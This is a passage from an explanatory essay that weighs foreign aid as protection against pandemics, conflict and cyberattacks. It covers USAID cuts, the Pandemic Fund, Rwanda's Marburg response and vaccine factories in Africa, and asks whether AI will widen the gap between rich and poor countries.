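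These studies are better evidence about cutting aid than about giving it. Rohner and colleagues say they measured the effect of a sudden disruption and did not show that more aid reduces conflict, according to AP's *A surge in violence followed Trump's cuts to USAID programs in Africa*. Closing a clinic overnight leaves its staff without pay and its patients without medicine, and opening one may not have the opposite effect as quickly. The findings still give donors a practical reason to announce cuts well in advance. None of the studies measured attacks on other countries, so they don't directly support the idea that aid protects donors from terrorists or hackers.

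### What does protection cost, and does it work?

Aid can target specific weaknesses, such as poor preparation for pandemics. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed at least $10.5 billion a year in extra international funding to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, which they helped set up that year, had awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants by late 2024.

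The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. Spending of $10.5 billion a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of such a loss by about 0.08 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.92 per cent. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the case for the spending depends partly on whether it visibly speeds up detection and response.

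There are some good signs. Rwanda, one of the world's poorer countries, identified an outbreak of Marburg virus in September 2024. The disease often kills about half the people who catch it, but only 15 of Rwanda's 66 patients died, and the outbreak was over by December. Rwanda had spent years building up its health service with a lot of foreign help. A broader study looked at 41 outbreaks in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Health workers detected 54 per cent within seven days, but they also reported the outbreak within a day and completed the first steps of a response within a week in only 27 per cent of cases.

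Money and medicine aren't enough to stop an outbreak quickly where people are fighting. When Ebola broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, health workers gave an effective vaccine to more than 300,000 people. But armed groups attacked clinics, and many residents distrusted the authorities. The outbreak lasted nearly two years and killed 2,287 people. Civil war can therefore weaken the world's defences against disease even if nobody in the war wants to harm outsiders.

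Vaccine factories are harder to justify than detection. Africa makes only about 1 per cent of the vaccines it uses, and the African Union wants to raise this to 60 per cent by 2040. The South African company Aspen prepared to sell its own brand of COVID-19 vaccine in 2022 but received no orders, because demand had collapsed and buyers could get cheaper or donated doses. A factory needs regular customers to be ready for an emergency. Gavi now offers up to $1.2 billion over ten years to African manufacturers that get their vaccines approved and win orders. More factories would also let more countries block exports, as India did in 2021, so neighbouring countries would benefit only if governments let the doses leave.

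Computer security probably offers the cheapest improvements, but donors tend to report how many people they have trained, which doesn't show how many attacks they have prevented. The United States gave Costa Rica $25 million after the cyberattacks of 2022, but much smaller sums can help. After a serious flaw called Heartbleed left many websites exposed in 2014, researchers scanned the internet for machines that still had it and emailed a randomly chosen half of their operators. About eight days later, 39.5 per cent of those emailed had started patching, compared with 26.8 per cent of the others. A warning costs almost nothing to send, but most operators still hadn't acted, and an email doesn't help an organisation that has nobody to read it.

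### Will AI widen the gap?

Most forecasters expect AI to help rich countries more, at least at first. IMF economists estimated in 2025 that AI's boost to growth in advanced economies could be more than twice that in low-income countries, which have fewer office jobs, less reliable electricity and poorer access to chips and data. *The Next Great Divergence*, a United Nations Development Programme report from December 2025, warned that AI could reverse the long narrowing of gaps between countries. UNCTAD, another UN body, reported that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40 per cent of the world's corporate research spending.

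The World Trade Organization projected in 2025 that, if poor countries fail to catch up in technology, AI would raise incomes by 2040 by about 14 per cent in high-income countries and 8 per cent in low-income ones. A high-income country that is now 20 times as rich as a low-income one would then be only about 21 times as rich. If poorer countries halved their shortfall in digital infrastructure and used AI more widely, incomes in the low-income ones would rise by 15 per cent. But these projections assume fairly ordinary growth. If AI systems took over most office work, or most research, their owners could pull much further ahead.

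So far, AI adoption matches the pessimists' view. Microsoft researchers estimated in January 2026 that about 25 per cent of working-age people in richer countries had used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14 per cent in poorer ones, and that the gap had widened slightly in six months.

Experiments in Kenya suggest that AI could help poorer users, but that access alone isn't enough. At 15 clinics in Nairobi, staff who used an AI assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than those without it, according to a 2025 study by the clinics' operator and OpenAI, which supplied the model. In another trial, an AI adviser did not raise small businesses' profits or revenues on average. Businesses that were already doing well improved, but struggling ones did worse, perhaps because the owners of struggling businesses asked for help with harder problems.

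A wider income gap wouldn't necessarily make the world more dangerous. If rich countries spent their extra income on better vaccines and safer software and then shared them, poor countries could be safer even as they fell further behind. The greater danger is that AI gives attackers everywhere new abilities before hospitals in poor countries have anyone to defend them.

### General aid or targeted protection?

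If rich countries had an extra $10.5 billion a year and wanted only to reduce the risk from dangerous technology, they would clearly do better to spend it on targeted protection than to divide it among everyone in low-income countries. Dividing it would give each person about $15 a year. Fearon and Laitin's estimate of how income affects civil war implies that even a permanent rise of that size would cut the odds of a war starting by less than 1 per cent. Spending the same money on laboratories, trained staff and early warning would meet the whole need that the WHO and the World Bank identified.

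The comparison becomes less one-sided over several decades. A laboratory that depends on a foreign grant may close when the donor loses interest, whereas a country whose economy grows steadily can pay for its own. General health spending can also end up protecting against outbreaks, as when Nigeria's polio workers helped to stop Ebola. Growth is a better goal than redistribution because it could eventually make grants unnecessary. But outsiders have had limited success in producing growth, and an outbreak could come before they learn how.

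Helping the poor can be justified without a security argument. Spill's *Do aid cuts fuel violent conflict in Africa* cites an estimate that USAID helped prevent nearly 92 million deaths between 2001 and 2021. That figure comes from a statistical model and could be far off, but preventing even a tenth as many deaths would be a strong moral reason for aid, whether or not the aid made Americans safer.

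Aid meant to protect the donor and aid meant to save lives can also go to different places. A government that cared only about its own safety would put a laboratory in a big city with an international airport before it drilled a well in a remote village, even though the well might save more lives for the same money.

Using aid as cover for security work can damage both. In 2011 the CIA ran a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan as part of its search for Osama bin Laden. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann later found that, after newspapers exposed the campaign, vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts with strong support for Islamist groups, relative to districts with little. Pakistan is one of two countries where wild polio still spreads.
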